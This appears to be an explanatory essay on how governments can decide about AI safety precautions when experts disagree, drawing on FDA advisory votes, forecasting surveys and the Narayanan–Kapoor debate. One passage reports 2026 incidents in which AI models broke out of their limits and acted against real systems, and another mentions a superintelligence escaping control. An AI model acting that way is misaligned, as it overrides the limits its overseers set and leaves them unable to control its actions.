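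Both rules also cover only the possibilities on the planner's list. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) quotes the economists Grant and Quiggin, who argue that if most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis of known risks makes the less familiar option look better than it is. To address this, the paper adds a category for everything the planner has not thought of and gives it a weight in the regret calculation. If the weight is high enough, the calculation favours the familiar option. The planner still has to choose the weight, which is the kind of judgement that maximin and minimax regret were supposed to avoid.

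### When acting works badly or does harm

So far the checks have been perfect and harmless. If they prevent only a fraction e of the loss, and cause harm H whether or not the system is dangerous, the threshold becomes

(C + H) / (e × L)

If tired clerks catch only half of the serious mistakes, the threshold doubles from 5% to 10%, and the minister's 10.5% is just high enough to justify the checks. If the checks also delay payments, costing claimants $0.5 million, the threshold rises to 15% and she should do without them.

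Experts who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about what to do. One may believe that clerks will catch most of the mistakes. Another may think that applicants' complaints would expose them anyway, or that the clerks will come to trust the system and miss errors they once would have noticed. If the checks make matters worse overall, no probability of danger would justify them. The minister needs her experts to estimate both the danger and how well each precaution works.

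### Agreeing in advance on what a result will mean

Two camps that disagree about what to do today may still agree on what to do after a test. Ruth puts the probability that an AI system is dangerous at 70% and Samir puts it at 30%, but both could expect to move to 90% if the system fails the test and to 10% if it passes. If safety checks are warranted above 50%, Ruth wants them now and Samir doesn't, but both can commit to introducing them if the system fails and doing without them if it passes.

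This works only if they agree about what the trial means. If Ruth's estimate would be 80% after a failure and 60% after a pass, and Samir's would be 40% and 20%, she would want the checks in both cases and he would want them in neither. Lowering the threshold to 30% would help a little, because both would then accept the checks after a failure and disagree only about what to do after a pass.

The commitment should name the test, who runs it, what score counts as a failure, who must act if that happens, and what money they will use. It also needs a deadline and a default outcome if the test hasn't been run by then, or one side can win by blocking the test.

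The wording of the trigger matters too. In LEAP's ninth wave, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed on 10 June, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension didn't count, because the company had already released the models. A law whose trigger used the same wording would not have taken effect either.

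A warning may also not come in time. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed 111 American national security practitioners and specialists for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. 39% were confident that reliable warning signs would precede AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, and 39% were skeptical. Respondents also said that no framework exists for turning a warning sign into a decision. A commitment to act if a specified sign appears would fill that gap, but anyone who expects no warning will want protection in place beforehand.

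### Precautions that suit both camps

Some precautions are worth their cost on either side's estimates. In LEAP's ninth wave, the median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster a 70% chance, that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament were much less worried about extinction than specialists were, but the two groups largely agree about harm of this size. They most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. A government can pay for manual backups at power stations without settling who is right about extinction.

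*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) describes a way to search for such measures without assigning probabilities. Raters judge each possible preparation against a list of crisis scenarios, and planners count the scenarios in which it meets set conditions. They can look for "no-regret" measures or for "insurance" measures, for which they count only scenarios of at least medium severity. The counts depend on which scenarios are listed. If the planners write eight scenarios about cyberattacks and two about pandemics, measures against cyberattacks will tend to get higher counts.

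### Who wins a tie

If the experts split 50 to 50, whether the system may run alone depends on the minister's rule. It may if the rule allows it unless most experts object, but not if the rule requires most experts to approve. Whoever wrote the rule may have done so years earlier, without thinking about this system.

Medical research has a similar default. Manski describes how researchers who compare a new treatment with an established one commonly start by assuming that both work equally well, and recommend keeping the established one unless the trial data reject that assumption. A new treatment can therefore do better in the trial and still not be recommended because the evidence wasn't strong enough.

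No rule binds the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when its advisory committees are closely divided. These committees, made up mostly of outside experts, vote in public on questions such as whether to approve a drug, and the agency then makes its own decision. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) examined 409 meetings from 2010 to 2021. Five votes on new drugs or new uses were tied, and the FDA approved four of the five.

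| Committee's vote on a new drug | Approved within a year | Approved by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | 85% | 97% |
| Against | 12% | 33% |

The agency approved the drug after four of five tied votes, which looks more like its response to a favourable vote than to an unfavourable one. But five cases are too few to show that a tie works in the drug's favour, since they are compatible with a long-run approval rate anywhere from about 30% to 99%. Researchers also disagree on how to count ties. Daval and colleagues left them out when they measured how often the agency followed its advisers, while *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*, which found three ties in 88 meetings, counted them as disagreements.

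An earlier study, *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (2019), covered 376 votes from 2008 to 2015, including votes on medical devices. Across those votes, the FDA went against its committees 22% of the time, and more often when the members were less united. A narrow majority therefore seems to influence the agency less than a large one.

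*When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (Brennan, 2019) reports that in 48 of the 83 cases, the agency declined to approve a new product that its committee had supported. In another 12, the committee asked for a safety measure, such as an added warning, and the agency did not take it within a year. The agency was stricter than its advisers in the first group and more lenient in the second, but it left things as they were in both, which suggests that the burden of proof lay with those who wanted a change.

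Many of those refusals were only delays, since the FDA later approved 29 of the 48 products. Daval and colleagues likewise found that drugs approved after an unfavourable vote had typically waited about 700 days, compared with 74 days after a favourable one. New evidence may have arrived between the vote and the approval. The votes may also predict the FDA's decisions without causing them, because the committee and the agency look at much of the same data.

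A narrower question can break a tie. In March 2019, an FDA committee split 7 to 7 on whether a dengue vaccine was safe for people aged 9 to 45. For those aged 9 to 17, it voted 10 to 4 that the vaccine was safe and 13 to 1 that it worked. The agency later approved the vaccine on more restrictive terms, according to BioSpace's *A Look at the Relationship Between FDA Advisory Committees*. The minister could similarly ask whether her system may answer simple claims on its own.

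For the remaining claims, she can decide how to treat a tie by considering how probable danger must be to justify acting. If the checks are worth buying at any probability above 5%, an even split over whether danger is more likely than not gives her a reason to buy them. If she waited for a majority to call the system dangerous, she would be treating a 5% threshold as though it were 50%.

### How much risk experts will tolerate

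LEAP's ninth wave also included a question about a far larger disaster, in which AI causes more than 10% of the people alive to die within five years. The median expert's estimate depended heavily on how fast AI advances by 2030.

| AI progress to 2030 | Chance by 2030 | Chance by 2050 | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

If a precaution is worth taking only when the chance by 2100 is above 5%, these experts' median estimates are high enough to justify it in the rapid world but not in the slow one. A government could commit to acting if progress turns out to be rapid, but by the same estimates, it would already have run a 1% risk by the time it was sure that progress was rapid.

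Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt governments to adopt protective rules before AI could kill so many people. A low estimate based on this expectation assumes that governments will act, so it will be too low if a minister treats it as a reason to do nothing.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked both how likely an AI catastrophe is and how much risk is acceptable, because a government can't determine the second from the first alone. Among the national security experts, 26% gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's summary, 40% gave at least a 5% chance. When asked how high a risk of catastrophe society should accept in exchange for the benefits of leading in AI, the largest group, 35%, said less than 1%, while 12% would accept 20% or more and 24% were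 too unsure to name a limit.

Only 56 people gave a definite answer to both questions. Of these, 45% put the risk in a higher range than the one they would tolerate, 39% put it in a lower range, and 16% put it in the same range. The report's headline is that 61% judged the risk to be "at or above" their own limit, but it would be equally accurate to say that 55% judged it to be at or below their limit. Both majorities include the people who put the risk in the same range as their limit. Without them, the experts are close to evenly divided, 25 to 22.

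The researchers recruited participants through professional networks, with support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. The figures may therefore not represent the profession, but they still show why agreement on a probability would not end the argument. Two officials who both put the risk at 3% will give opposite advice if one would tolerate a risk of 1% and the other 10%.

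### The dispute over using risk estimates in policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say governments should not base policy on estimates of extinction risk. They argue that nobody has comparable past cases or a tested theory for extinction caused by AI, so the estimates rest only on personal judgement. By contrast, an insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can combine physics with records of small asteroid impacts to estimate the risk of a large one.

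They add that a forecaster's record can't show whether that judgement is sound, because exaggerating rare dangers barely lowers a score. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a probability below 1%, even for one-in-a-million events. With common scoring methods, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts, or even a trillion, to tell with confidence which forecaster is better.

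This worries Narayanan and Kapoor because the action threshold, C / L, is close to zero when the loss L is human extinction, so a guess of 1% is enough to justify stopping AI development. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward makes it rational to believe in God. They also hold that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. On this view, those who want restrictions must prove their case, and there will be no restrictions if experts remain evenly divided.

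One reader replied beneath the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, or that they would increase the danger, as the essay claims. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a response from an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, defends probabilities because they make it possible to track who is usually right about AI progress. That is true, but Narayanan and Kapoor already accept forecasts of AI progress. They object to using forecasts of extinction, and a record of accuracy about AI progress is little help in judging those.

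In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that demanding firm evidence before acting favours inaction, because the available evidence is skewed. Companies choose what to disclose, some harms are hard to measure, and an unprecedented disaster leaves no data until it happens. They point out that tobacco and fossil fuel interests also asked for more research before anyone acted. A former head of research at British American Tobacco later called the demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay".

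These examples show that people can misuse a demand for evidence, but Casper and colleagues chose cases in which the danger was real. Kapoor and Narayanan give examples on the other side in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026. For instance, they recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software because it feared that criminals would use it. It later lifted most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Neither set of examples can show how often early warnings about technology turn out to be right.

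Casper and colleagues' most useful distinction is between rules about what developers may do and rules about how they do it. They accept that poor evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban on certain uses, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt rules that produce evidence, such as requirements to register large models, report incidents and let outsiders assess the risks. Such rules resemble the minister's study because they cost much less than a ban and can change a later decision. Casper and colleagues answer the objection that these rules may lead to stricter regulation by arguing that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers.

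The two sides largely agree on these measures. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend transparency requirements, incident reporting and whistleblower protection because these help however AI develops. They wrote in 2026 that the US federal government had still taken no concrete action even where the camps agree, so expert disagreement can't be the reason for that delay.

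Events in the summer of 2026 strengthened the case for such rules. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe several incidents that July and August in which AI models broke out of their limits and acted against real systems. The disclosures varied in detail and rigour, which made it harder to tell whether the models or badly written test instructions were to blame. Small-scale loss of control has now happened, though the incidents don't show how likely extinction is.

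The two sides still disagree about restricting who can have powerful AI. In the 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that compromise won't work, because the same measure would have opposite effects depending on which side is right. Publishing model weights would help many people build defences if AI is an ordinary technology, but could let a superintelligence escape control. In their 2026 essay, they add that restrictions would keep powerful AI from others for at most a few months, and that enforcing them would take ever greater government powers. They prefer to spend on resilience, for example by helping hospitals and power grid operators find weaknesses in their software before attackers do.

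They concede that limiting access may help in the short run by giving defenders time to prepare. How much a few months would help, and what drawbacks the restrictions would have, are narrower questions than the probability of extinction and easier to answer with evidence. A minister who asked both sides only for that probability would miss much of their disagreement.

### How to report a split

Robert Califf, then head of the FDA, said in 2023 that the purpose of an advisory committee was "not to produce gladiator votes" but to get advice, according to the consumer newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills. A tally leaves out a lot, including how sure each member was. One member of the agency's cancer drug committee said of a yes-or-no vote, "It was 51-49 in my head".

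Such hesitation seems uncommon on that committee, though. Greenberg, Hopen and colleagues (2025), in *Difficulty With Binary Voting Among FDA Oncology Advisory Committee Members*, read the explanations that members gave for 990 votes and found signs of difficulty in only 9%. Members struggled more when the FDA asked whether a drug's benefits outweighed its risks than when it asked directly whether to approve the drug. The researchers conclude that yes-or-no votes capture most members' views, and that numerical votes would add detail but might be harder to interpret. They could check for difficulty only because members explain their votes aloud, and AI surveys seldom ask people to explain their answers.

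The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, asks its authors to rate evidence as limited, medium or robust and, separately, to rate agreement as low, medium or high. They combine the two ratings into a level of confidence. Where they can, they also express probability in terms with fixed meanings, such as "likely" for at least 66% and "about as likely as not" for 33% to 66%.

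Rating evidence and agreement separately would help the minister tell a panel split into two confident camps from one whose members are all unsure. The split panel might get a rating of robust evidence with low agreement, and the unsure panel one of limited evidence with high agreement. "About as likely as not" could describe either panel, so it should never appear without the ratings.

More than 100 experts wrote the International AI Safety Report 2026, with the backing of some 30 countries. It mostly describes disagreement in prose, which leaves room for each side's reasons, but a reader can't easily tell whether "some experts" means a tenth of the field or half of it. Neither body tells governments which policy to adopt, so neither calculates an action threshold. A minister's adviser can calculate one, because the adviser knows what the decision would cost.

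For the minister's system, the adviser could write that 52 of 100 experts put the danger above 5%, the level at which the checks are worth their cost, and 48 put it below. Most of the 52 said about 20%, and most of the 48 said about 1%. The two groups disagree mainly about claimants with unusual circumstances, and a trial on their claims would take three months. Checking every reply until the trial ends would cost $25,000, and the minister could stop the checks at any time.
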